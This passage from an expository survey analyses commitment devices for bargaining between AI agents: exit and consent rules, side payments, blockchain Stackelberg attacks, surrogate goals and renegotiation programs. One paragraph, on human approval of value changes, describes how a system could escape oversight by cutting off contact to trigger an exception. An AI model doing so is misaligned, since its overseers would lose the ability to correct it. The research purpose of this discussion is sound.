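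Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, finds the same pattern in a simpler game. As in Dutta's game with uncertain penalties, players whose demands clash must each stick or give in. Giving in costs player 1 an amount k<sub>1</sub>, and player 2 an amount k<sub>2</sub>, for every unit conceded, and both players know these costs from the start. In every equilibrium where neither player randomises, the demands z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> exactly use up what is available, and

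k<sub>2</sub>/(1 + k<sub>1</sub>) ≤ z<sub>2</sub>/z<sub>1</sub> ≤ (1 + k<sub>2</sub>)/k<sub>1</sub>.

With 100 to divide, the formula gives these ranges:

| Player 1's cost per unit | Player 2's cost per unit | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 to 92 |
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 4 | 1 | 67 to 83 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 to 52 |

Extreme demands backfire here too. Suppose both costs are 1 and player 1 demands 80. Player 2 can then demand slightly more than 40. It won't concede, because conceding would get it 20 at a cost of slightly more than 20. Player 1 would still get almost 60 by conceding, at a cost of about 20, so it backs down and player 2 ends up with just over 40 instead of 20.

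Talks never fail in these equilibria, but the players can still make mistakes. If both demand 60 by accident, a player that gives way gets 40, minus a penalty for each of the 20 units it concedes. With a penalty of 1 per unit it keeps 20, which is better than the nothing it would get in a deadlock. With a penalty above 2 per unit it would lose by giving way, so both players stick to their demands and get nothing. Each player also does better by raising its own penalty. Agents that set their own penalties may therefore set them high enough to turn a mistake into a deadlock, and a platform that wanted to prevent this would have to cap them.

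### Withdrawing when demands collide

Agents could avoid getting stuck with incompatible demands by adding a clause to their commitments such as "I withdraw my demand if yours is incompatible with it". If two agents dividing 100 both lock in 60 before seeing each other's commitment, the clause would free them to negotiate again. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that such a clause would solve the problem for two AI systems, because each might expect the other to exploit the clause by demanding more, and so keep its own commitment unconditional.

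This objection is right if the rival can read the clause before choosing its demand and the agent, once it withdraws, accepts whatever is left. Against such an agent, a rival does best to lock in nearly all of the 100. The objection is weaker if the rival can't read the clause in time, because a clause it doesn't know about can't encourage it to demand more. The clause then works as insurance, though an agent that bargains often will struggle to keep its habits secret.

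An agent can also make the clause reciprocal, so that it drops its demand of 60 only if the rival's commitment contains the same clause. Suppose that two agents with the clause would split the 100 evenly. A rival that reads the agent's commitment before making its own then gets 50 by adopting the clause, 40 by giving way and nothing by locking in 60 without it, so it adopts the clause. But if the rival had already locked in 60 without the clause, the two demands would still be incompatible.

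Another solution is to limit what the rival can gain from a clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent creates no perverse incentive if it accepts only fallback outcomes that are no better for the rival than giving in completely. If the agent demands 60, a rival that gives in gets 40, so it can't get more than 40 by provoking a clash.

Even this clause gives agents less reason to avoid a clash. Suppose that under it, two agents that both lock in a demand for 60 get 40 each instead of nothing. Locking in is then never worse than staying flexible, and it is better whenever the other agent is flexible. Both may therefore lock in and get 40, less than the 48 each could expect when the risk of getting nothing discouraged locking in. The Center expects agents to take part in such arrangements only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

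### A tentative period

Another proposal would give agents time to notice a collision before their commitments become final. Agents would register commitments on a shared platform, which would record when each one arrived and make it binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ended, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which it would reveal only after the delay. The agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

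Suppose A registers a demand of 60 and B registers the same demand a second later. If A keeps its demand, B does best to withdraw and get 40 instead of nothing, and if A withdraws, B does best to keep its own and get 60 instead of 50. A can predict B's decision, so it keeps its demand and gets 60. The agents avoid the collision, and they can use the delay to look for a deal that both prefer.

The seals are meant to prevent a second race, in which each agent tries to be the first to prove that it won't withdraw. Anyone who learns an agent's decision early can cancel its commitment. An agent might get around this by publicly paying a trusted intermediary to submit a fixed decision on its behalf. B might also stand firm after registering second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol still rewards A for being one second faster, so agents would race to register. The biggest difficulty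 is getting everyone to use the platform, because an agent that wanted to commit instantly could do so somewhere else.

Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext already have a tentative period in the half hour before trading opens. Traders can publicly post, change and withdraw orders, and only those still standing at the opening count. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) shows that such orders can influence others even though traders can withdraw them without penalty. In the paper's model, chances to revise a plan come at random times, so a player may not get a chance to change the last plan it posted. In games like Chicken, this almost always leads to a single outcome, which depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise. If the players can't see each other's plans, the tentative period has no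 effect.

A platform could reduce the advantage of moving first by charging more for later changes. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav model players who announce actions and can change them until a deadline, at a cost that rises over time. With two players who can move often enough, the outcome almost never depends on who moves first. It can in exactly symmetric games, which two copies of the same AI model with equal stakes might play. The result also does not hold in general for three or more players.

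### Exit rules in simulated financial crises

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested commitments with different exit rules on AI agents. Their framework, FRAIL, simulates three situations:

- In a bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying to the end if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave.
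- In debt rollover, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose own assets mature later.
- In crowdfunding, 14 of 15 backers have to pledge before a project can launch.

Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played each version five times, and one model filled all the roles in each game. The table shows how often the games ended in failure.

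| Type of commitment | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid, with no exit | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid, requested by the bank, borrower or founder, with exit after one round's notice | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition formed by the participants, with exit after notice | 26% | 43% | 14% |

The commitments with exits did better than the paid ones in bank runs and debt rollover. In crowdfunding, the paid commitments had the fewest failures, although coalitions launched their projects sooner, in round 1.3 on average compared with round 3.3. In bank runs, coalitions and unpaid agreements differed by only one game in 35. Results also varied widely between models. With coalitions, Claude Sonnet 5 went from no surviving banks to five out of five, but the two GPT models saved only one bank in ten games.

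The experiment can't isolate the effect of the right to leave, because other conditions changed with it. The bank had to pay for commitments that had no exit, and each promised payment added to its debts and brought it closer to insolvency. It therefore made few offers, and depositors committed 8.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. Coalition members also formed their own group and could see who else had joined and how much they had deposited. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their designs combine such differences and suggest further tests to separate them. A direct test would offer the same unpaid coalition with and without an exit.

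They also do not report how often agents left. In a bank run, leaving a coalition took three rounds, and a member that left could never return. Banks without commitments moved towards insolvency from the opening rounds, so a member that joined at the start could not leave during much of the dangerous period. The coalition may have worked because it was hard to leave quickly. Exit requests could also spread alarm, since other members could see them and ask to leave too.

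Early commitments seem to have reassured the other agents. When participants committed more than 45% of their funds within the first three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Part of this gap may have arisen because more cautious models both committed less and withdrew more. All the commitments in FRAIL were promises to stay or contribute, so the simulations provide no evidence about threats.

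### Whether exits weaken threats more than promises

Some exit rules treat promises and threats differently. The table shows how exit rules apply to the seller and the extortionist from the earlier bond example, once the buyer has paid and the property owner has refused.

| To withdraw, an agent must | Seller, after payment | Extortionist, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Withdraws (10 instead of 4) | Withdraws (0 instead of −2) |
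| Pay a penalty of 7 | Delivers (4 instead of 3) | Destroys the property (−2 instead of −7) |
| Return whatever it received | Delivers (4 instead of 0) | Withdraws (0 instead of −2) |
| Get the other side's consent | Delivers | Destroys the property unless they make a deal |

If a party can withdraw from a commitment after giving a full refund, its promises remain credible but its threats are not. Gauthier wanted rational agents to honour a commitment only if they end up better off than if they had never made it, and this rule achieves that mechanically. It requires only a record of payments, not an estimate of what would have happened without the commitment.

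The refund rule has gaps, though. A farmer can't hand back a neighbour's day of work. A seller whose costs rise above 10 can refund the buyer and leave them without the goods. An extortionist can evade the rule by having an accomplice pay them 7 in advance to destroy the property. The extortionist would have to return the 7 to withdraw, so the refund would work like a bond. The rule would also weaken useful threats, such as a declining state's threat to fight later.

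Requiring both sides' consent to cancel the threat weakens it less. The owner would lose 15 if the extortionist carried it out, so the owner would agree to cancel it, but the extortionist can charge for agreeing. Together they save 17 by avoiding the destruction. If they share that saving equally, the owner pays 6.5 instead of 10.

A right to withdraw from a commitment after giving notice can prevent a threatened harm only if the notice period ends before the harm occurs. Suppose an extortionist has committed to attacking if an owner refuses to pay. If the attack is due the day after a refusal and withdrawing takes a week, the extortionist can't withdraw in time. If the attack is due a week after the refusal and withdrawing takes a day, the extortionist would withdraw, and an owner who knew this could safely refuse. The same right would let a seller keep the buyer's money and withdraw before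 delivery, so protecting promises also requires that a seller who withdraws refund the buyer.

Threats can also survive when both sides can change their minds for some time. Caruana and Einav describe a firm that threatens to fight a newcomer to its market. If the newcomer enters and the firm fights, the firm gets 2 and the newcomer gets −10. If they share the market, the firm gets 5 and the newcomer gets 3. The newcomer would save 10 by leaving a fight, whereas the firm would gain only 3 by ending it. As the cost of changing course rises, the firm is therefore the first to become unwilling to back down. The newcomer foresees this and stays out, so the firm gets 12 without fighting. If the newcomer could have committed first, it would have entered and the firm would have shared the market.

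### When a human can stop the agent

A human who can override a commitment may have the same temptation to cheat that the commitment was meant to remove. Once the buyer has paid, the seller's human owner could cancel the delivery and keep the 10, so a buyer who knows about the override won't pay.

The override does not necessarily have this effect if the owner still has to pay the penalty. With a bond of 7, the owner does better by letting the delivery go ahead, so the promise remains credible even though the human can stop the agent in an emergency. The extortionist's threat remains credible for the same reason.

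The override makes the most difference to threats that would be ruinous to carry out, such as a threat of nuclear war. A leader would forfeit almost any bond to stop such a war, so a penalty for using the override can't make these threats credible again.

If an outsider, such as a court, held the override, the owner would not be tempted to use it to keep the buyer's money. The outsider could also waive the penalty for an agent that abandoned a threat. But it would then have to judge which commitments were threats, which raises all the difficulties of setting a no-deal baseline.

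Requiring human approval can also block changes that would make a conflict less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers forbidding an AI system to change its values without approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a goal designed to make threats against it less destructive. The Center suggests an exception for such a goal when the system can't reach any human. The developers would then need a reliable way to confirm that nobody was reachable, because a system could otherwise escape oversight by cutting off contact and using the exception.

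## Agreements that need every party's consent

A consent rule stops a commitment from taking effect until every party has agreed to it, whereas exit rules limit the damage after someone has made a bad commitment. Dafoe and colleagues raise the idea of consent while looking for capabilities that help agents reach mutual gains more than they help agents coerce each other. They suggest cheap talk as a candidate, since an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. They also ask whether multilateral commitment devices, such as legal contracts, might be another.

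The argument for requiring every party's consent is that nobody signs a contract that would leave them worse off than refusing. Suppose the extortionist from the earlier bond example has no bond and can only offer the property owner a contract in which the owner pays 10 and the extortionist leaves the property alone. Without a bond the threat is not credible, so the owner keeps 15 by refusing but only 5 by signing. The buyer and seller in the same example both gain from a contract that fines the seller for not delivering, so they both sign.

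### One-sided offers of money

Unilateral commitments can cause trouble even when agents can only promise each other money. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players make binding offers, before a game begins, to pay each other depending on the moves made in it. The offers are free to make, visible to everyone, and don't need the recipient's consent.

In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people can each spend 5 on a unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each ends up with 2. If only one contributes, that person ends up with −1 and the other with 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

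It might seem enough for each to offer the other 2 for contributing, which would remove the gain from free riding. But if Column makes that offer, Row can do better by offering Column 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. The payoffs then become:

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row has in effect fined itself for contributing, so it won't contribute no matter what Column does. Column then gets 0.1 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't, so it contributes. Row ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, although their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. Column has the same incentive, so the two generous offers aren't stable.

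Jackson and Wilkie attribute the failure to what each player could secure if only that player could make offers. In this game, each could secure 3, but no outcome gives both players 3. By the same test, cooperation is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. There, Row could pay Column just over 1 to cooperate while Row defected, but Row would then end up with slightly less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation.

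A promise of money can also have the effect of a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a version of Chicken in which Row gets 1 and Column gets 2 if only Row swerves. If only Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. If they crash, each gets −10. Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. Swerving when Column goes straight would then leave Row with −19, which is worse than crashing, so Row is sure to go straight, as if Row had thrown away the steering wheel. Column therefore has to swerve, and Row never pays the 20.

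Adding a third player makes cooperation easier. A player can promise a large payment to each of the other two if it breaks its word. With only two players, the recipient could cancel such a promise by offering to refund the payment. With three, a recipient would have to refund both payments after receiving only one. The third player can be an escrow agent. However, Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of the original game, including the bad ones, also survives when there are three or more players.

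The order of commitments matters too. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) models an adviser, such as a shopkeeper, who knows whether a product is sound, and a customer who doesn't. Either can commit to payments, such as a refund or a tip. If both commit at once, their combined payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the customer commits first, the best combined payoff is always possible, but a worse result than any without payments may also be possible.

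### Adding a right to refuse

A simple right to turn down payments doesn't solve the problem. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada 2003) shows this with the same public-good game. Each player now announces in advance which payments it will accept as well as which it will make. To deter Row from free riding, Column has to accept compensation from Row whenever Column contributes alone. Row can exploit this by offering only 1.5 in that case and refusing all payments from Column. Column's best choice is then to contribute alone, which gives Column 0.5 and Row 2.5.

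Cooperation becomes possible if each player's acceptance can depend on the offers everyone has made. Column can then make its acceptance of Row's payments conditional on Row having made the agreed offer. In one version, a single refusal also cancels the agreed payments, so both players return to the original game and get 0. Yamada proves that the players can then sustain any outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as each player gets at least what it would get in some equilibrium of the original game.

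Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) use a simpler rule in *Get It in Writing*, an earlier version of the work by Haupt and colleagues on trained agents. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. They prove that if contracts can be detailed enough, every equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. This is because the proposer keeps whatever remains after giving the others just enough to sign, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

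In the public-good game, Row could propose that both contribute and that Column pay Row almost 2. Column would get 0 by refusing, so it signs. The total is back to 4, but Row takes nearly all of it. Column may do no better than the 0.1 it got when Row could make one-sided offers. Requiring consent prevents the waste here but doesn't make the split fairer. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably help, since Christoffersen and colleagues find that the total may then fall short again.

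Geffner and colleagues consider a vote in which any player can void all the offers. They describe a joint project from which the first player would gain 10 and the second would lose 3. If either goes ahead without the other, both lose 2, and if neither goes ahead, both get 0. Once the first player has decided to go ahead, the second would lose 2 by staying out, so an offer of 1 is enough to get the second player to join. The second player then ends up with −2, worse off than if nobody could make offers. With a vote, the second player can hold out for a payment of 6, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3.

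Geffner and colleagues think such a vote is usually unrealistic because it lets players annul each other's binding contracts. They propose instead that players add promises in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. With a cap of 1, the first player reaches 6 in six rounds. If anyone departs from the plan, the players stop and both get 0. The same cap would defeat Row's trick in Chicken, because Row has to promise more than 11 to make swerving worse than crashing, and Column could stop the process after the first round.

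The stepwise method can support any division of the highest total that leaves each player better off than in the original equilibrium, except in some games where one small promise can destroy that equilibrium. The players still have to agree on a division. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default, such as an equal split of the gain.

### Signing under pressure

The argument that contracts can't be used for extortion holds only if the owner can safely refuse to sign. If the extortionist has already posted the bond of 7, the owner expects to lose 15 by refusing, so they sign. The contract need only describe a payment for protection. It may even help the extortionist, because it lets an owner without cash make a binding promise to pay later. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed under duress, but a program that checks signatures can't detect duress.

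Lawful one-sided offers can also put pressure on a signer. As Jackson and Wilkie point out, people negotiating a joint contract know what each could do with one-sided offers if the talks failed. Suppose that in the public-good game only Row can make such offers. If the talks fail, Row expects 2.9 and Column expects 0.1. A contract under which both contribute would add 1 to the total, and splitting that gain equally would give Row 3.4 and Column 0.6. If neither could make one-sided offers, both would get 0 if the talks failed, and an equal split of the gain from a contract would give them 2 each. Consent-based devices therefore protect the weaker side much less if the stronger side can also bind itself alone.

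The right to propose is also valuable. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect agents to compete for the position that captures most of the gain. An agent might, for example, flood a network with traffic so that its rivals' commitments don't arrive. Agents can end up racing to make the only offer even though a take-it-or-leave-it offer isn't extortion, since refusing it leaves the other side where it started.

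### People who never sign

The extortionist's bond is an agreement between two willing parties, the extortionist and whoever holds the deposit. The bet that lets Schelling's house buyer refuse to pay more than $16,000 is also an agreement between willing parties. A consent rule blocks these commitments only if it also requires consent from the people they are meant to influence.

Price fixing is the standard case of a voluntary agreement that harms outsiders. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that sell the same product, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. If a monopoly would earn 100, the firms can earn 50 each by both charging the monopoly price. Either could take almost all of the 100 by cutting its price slightly, but if each promises to pay the other 50 if it does this, neither gains by undercutting.

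In another of their examples, one-sided offers can't sustain a cartel. Two firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 60 minus their total output. Competing firms charge 20 and earn 400 each, while a cartel would charge 30 and earn 900 in total. But if only one firm could make offers, it would get at least 720 by producing 36 units and paying its rival to produce nothing. No division of 900 gives both firms 720, so the cartel fails. A contract that bound both firms and excluded further offers could sustain the cartel. Customers would then pay 30 instead of 20, so requiring both firms' consent makes the commitment device more harmful in this case.

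Dafoe and colleagues give other examples of harmful cooperation, including reputation systems that help criminals trade on the dark web and bidders who collude in auctions. They note that societies forbid many such arrangements, which means someone other than the signers has to judge the agreement. A commitment platform would also have to judge the agreements made on it. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) describes a smart contract that invites a blockchain's users to join a coalition to attack the blockchain. Under the paper's assumptions, it is rational for users to join and to report truthfully how much power they can contribute. The process takes two rounds of messages.

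### One-sided pledges that add up to a contract

A rule that allowed only multilateral commitments would also need a way to recognise them. The National Popular Vote compact is a hard case because it consists of separate pledges by US states, which take effect once the members control 270 of the 538 presidential electors, a majority. A ban on unilateral commitments would rule out these pledges if it were applied to each one separately. A platform that allowed unilateral *conditional* commitments would allow the pledges, but it would also allow Row's program for demanding the 45% deal.

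The compact would also affect states that haven't joined, because once it took effect, its members' electors would decide the election regardless of how other states assigned theirs. Supporters can reply that every voter in those other states would count equally. Whether this harms outsiders depends on whether the relevant outsiders are states or voters, which the number of signatories doesn't determine.

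Smart contracts also make the distinction between individual commitments and joint agreements less clear. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), each player deploys a program that fixes how it will respond to the others, and an outcome is possible when all the responses are consistent. For example, two investors could each lock up a deposit in a program that invests 100 if the other invests 100. Neither needs the other's signature, but together the programs have the same effect as a joint contract. The paper shows that such programs can bring about efficient outcomes that wouldn't be stable in the ordinary game.

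### Moving first on a blockchain

The systems that record joint contracts also let a single agent deploy a program that can't be changed afterward. An agent can use such a program to commit first and leave the others to respond, which economists call Stackelberg leadership. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) demonstrates this kind of attack on auctions and on the systems that set fees for using a blockchain.

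In an auction, a commitment can benefit both bidders at the expense of a seller who never agreed to it. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10, so competition would push the price to about 10. One bidder deploys a program that will bid 10 if the rival bids anything. If the rival stays out, the program will bid almost nothing and pay the rival 1. The rival can't gain by bidding, so it takes the 1. The first bidder gains about 9, and the seller loses nearly the whole price.

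Whoever runs the commitment device may exploit it too. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who order a blockchain's transactions can see what other agents have committed to do, then insert their own trades just before or after. Agents could try to hide their commitments until they take effect, but then other agents couldn't respond to them in time.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest contracts that forbid any other contract between the same parties, which would stop a signer from undoing a joint agreement with a one-sided offer. Such a clause would be hard to enforce between AI agents on an open network. An agent could make the forbidden offer from another account, and Sun and colleagues consider identity checks impractical because software can easily pose as many agents.

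## Commitments that lower the cost of failed bargaining

Requiring every party to sign a contract can block a bad one, but it can't make two sides with incompatible demands agree. A safe Pareto improvement makes failed talks less destructive. The parties commit beforehand to a milder outcome if they can't agree, then bargain as they would have anyway.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could accept a lottery that gives each of them the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that AI systems could instead simulate the war and abide by the result. Human precedents include single combat and counting coup, a custom among Plains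 Indians in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

In symbols, let p be the strategies the parties would originally have used, U<sub>i</sub>(p) what party i gets from them, and f a change to those strategies. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

U<sub>i</sub>(f(p)) ≥ U<sub>i</sub>(p) for every party i and every p,

and at least one party does strictly better for some p. The improvement is safe because it holds for every p, so nobody has to predict how the talks would have gone. Ordinary compromises lack this property. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, a 2025 paper, compares a game of Chicken with a payment of $5 to each player. Which is better depends on how they would have played Chicken, and a driver who expected the other to swerve may refuse the money.

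According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published a post about it in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general concept and its first formal model in 2022. In their model, people delegate a game to representatives, whose goals they can change.

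### Surrogate goals

The early version was the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what someone values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

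In the earlier extortion example, the extortionist broke even when one owner in six paid 10. Destroying the other five properties cost the extortionist 10 and their owners 75. If all the owners had agents with a surrogate goal, the extortionist could burn 2 for each refusal instead of destroying the property. One owner would still pay 10 and the extortionist would still spend 10, but the five who refused would lose nothing. Surrogate goals therefore remove the damage from failed threats but don't help victims who pay.

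The agent must not refuse surrogate threats more often than real ones because nothing real is at stake, or the extortionist would go back to threatening the property. But treating both kinds of threat exactly alike gives the extortionist no reason to switch to surrogate threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that the agent concede to surrogate threats that would be slightly cheaper to carry out, such as burning 1.9 instead of 2. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this is hard to calibrate, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

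Surrogate goals could also attract new extortionists. People who would never dare to destroy someone else's building might still threaten to burn their own money, which is far less likely to get them punished. The Center's definition addresses this by comparing a surrogate threat with an equally credible threat to the original goal. An agent that followed this definition would ignore anyone who couldn't have credibly threatened the original goal, but it would have to be able to identify them.

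Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn as much money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a method using three separate prompts both did much better, and about equally well. The first prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, and the second asked it to rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one. The third asked for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals, so the model couldn't reason that the threat was harmless. The three-prompt method also had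 the fewest side effects in tests of general ability and of situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat.

These results cover only the victim's side, and the fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. For a surrogate goal to work, the threatener must also believe that the agent has it. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test whether threateners would believe this or threaten the surrogate goal instead.

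### Renegotiation programs

A surrogate goal changes what one agent cares about. A renegotiation program leaves both agents' goals alone and adds a clause to their bargaining strategies. As DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it, the program works like this:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If both have the clause, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
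3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program names one that is at least as good for both. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they carry out the original one.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A and B negotiate over the values of a powerful new AI system. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With a renegotiation clause, both would propose that if talks fail, each side tries to take over without using any doomsday device.

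Suppose full control is worth 100, the doomsday device leaves each side with −100, and the milder struggle is worth 10 to A and 20 to B on average. The table lists A's payoff first and includes a case where B demands only 50, which makes the demands compatible.

| Demands | Original programs | Both add the clause |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50, B demands 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A demands 50, B demands 80 | −100, −100 | 10, 20 |

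A's program demands 50 and B's demands 80, whether or not the other program has the clause. The clause changes only what happens after the demands clash. It raises A's payoff by 110 and B's by 120, and neither side has to concede that the other's demand is fair.

The Center counts such clauses as cooperative commitments for this reason. They don't make conflict more likely, as raising one's demand would, or invite exploitation, as lowering it would. They also don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's story, which went to war over rival definitions of bullying, could have used such clauses to avoid most of the damage while keeping their definitions.

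### Whether each side would join

Both sides gain if both add the clause, but each has to decide for itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that adding it can't leave a side worse off. If the other side has no clause, or proposes a different outcome, the program does what it would have done without the clause. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as they would have without it.

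This argument assumes that the other side doesn't punish agents for having the clause. Suppose B's program demands 80 from anyone with the clause and 50 from everyone else. If A insists on 50, it gets 50 without the clause and only 10 with it, so A won't adopt the clause. A can protect itself with a clause that offers the milder outcome only when B demands no more than it would have without the clause. B would then lose the milder outcome by demanding more.

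That protection requires A to verify what B's program would have done in a situation that never arises. The protection also may not work against a rival that never accepts the clause itself and bargains harder with anyone who has one, which the Center sees as a serious possibility. Such a rival may deliberately look only at crude signs, such as whether a clause exists, because it fears that studying A's program closely would leave the rival itself open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the two sides submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's exactly. Lin and colleagues describe neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents, so AI systems might have to hand such bargaining over to ordinary code.

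### The temptation to demand more

Making conflict milder can also give the parties a reason to demand more before they write their programs. Suppose B can demand either 50, which A would certainly accept, or 80, which A might refuse. Without the clause, a refusal leaves B with −100, so B does better on average by demanding 80 only if the probability that A accepts is above 5/6. With the clause, a refusal leaves B with 20, and the probability only has to be above 1/2.

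If B thinks the chance is 70%, it will demand 50 without the clause and 80 with it. If A then insists on 50, A gets 10 instead of 50. The clause improves the outcome for any given pair of demands, but here it makes A worse off by raising B's demand.

The Center discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

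B can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose B expects A to have the clause, so it writes a program that demands 80 from everyone. A then does better to add the clause, because it would get −100 if it insisted on 50 instead. But B would have demanded only 50 if it had known that A wouldn't add the clause, so A would have been better off if nobody had invented it. The Center hasn't settled whether agents need to meet the second condition, and it can't yet define either condition precisely.

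### Improving every outcome at once

This temptation arises because the clause makes conflict less damaging but doesn't change the payoff from giving way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a method that can improve both outcomes. The players write down their moves, and a contract turns each combination of moves into real actions. The paper calls this a token game because the written moves have no effect without the contract.

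*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Besides daring or swerving, player 2 can concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Without a contract, player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6, so a contract can use the extra value to make both players better off.

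| Moves chosen | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If at least one player writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 either 3, 4 or 5, whichever produces the payoffs in the table. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5-in-12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

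The token game replaces every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. In both versions, a player does better by daring only if the probability that the other dares is below one-sixth. A crash is less harmful, but the player who gives way also gets more, so daring is no more attractive than before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume people will play two games with the same structure in the same way. That seems reasonable for software that maximises its score, but a person who would never risk the original crash might risk the milder one.

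This method needs extra value to distribute. If player 2 couldn't concede, every outcome except the crash would total 6, and payments between the players couldn't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside bettor. If both players write "dare", they instead choose a harmless outcome worth 6 in total and pay the bettor 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a real crash. The bettor pays them for this contract in advance. If the bettor expects each player to dare one time in six, and so both to dare one time in 36, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds, to the bettor. The players split this payment and keep it whatever happens.

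The bettor would profit if both players dared, so it must have no way to influence them. The players must also be able to pay 24, but some conflicts would do far more damage than either side could pay for.

### Choosing the same improvement

When several safe improvements are available, the parties may disagree about which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both owners get nothing if they don't meet. Each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, so the talks fail. If each assistant then proposes its owner's favourite slot as the improvement, the renegotiation fails too.

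The solution is for each assistant to propose a set of outcomes. The first accepts slot 1 or slot 3, and the second accepts slot 2 or slot 3, so they meet in slot 3. Accepting slot 3 gives the second assistant's owner no more than they would get if their assistant gave in and accepted slot 1, because both slots are worth 1 to them. Each assistant can also add slot 3 only against rivals that would otherwise refuse to agree, so it keeps its chance of getting its favourite slot from a more accommodating rival.

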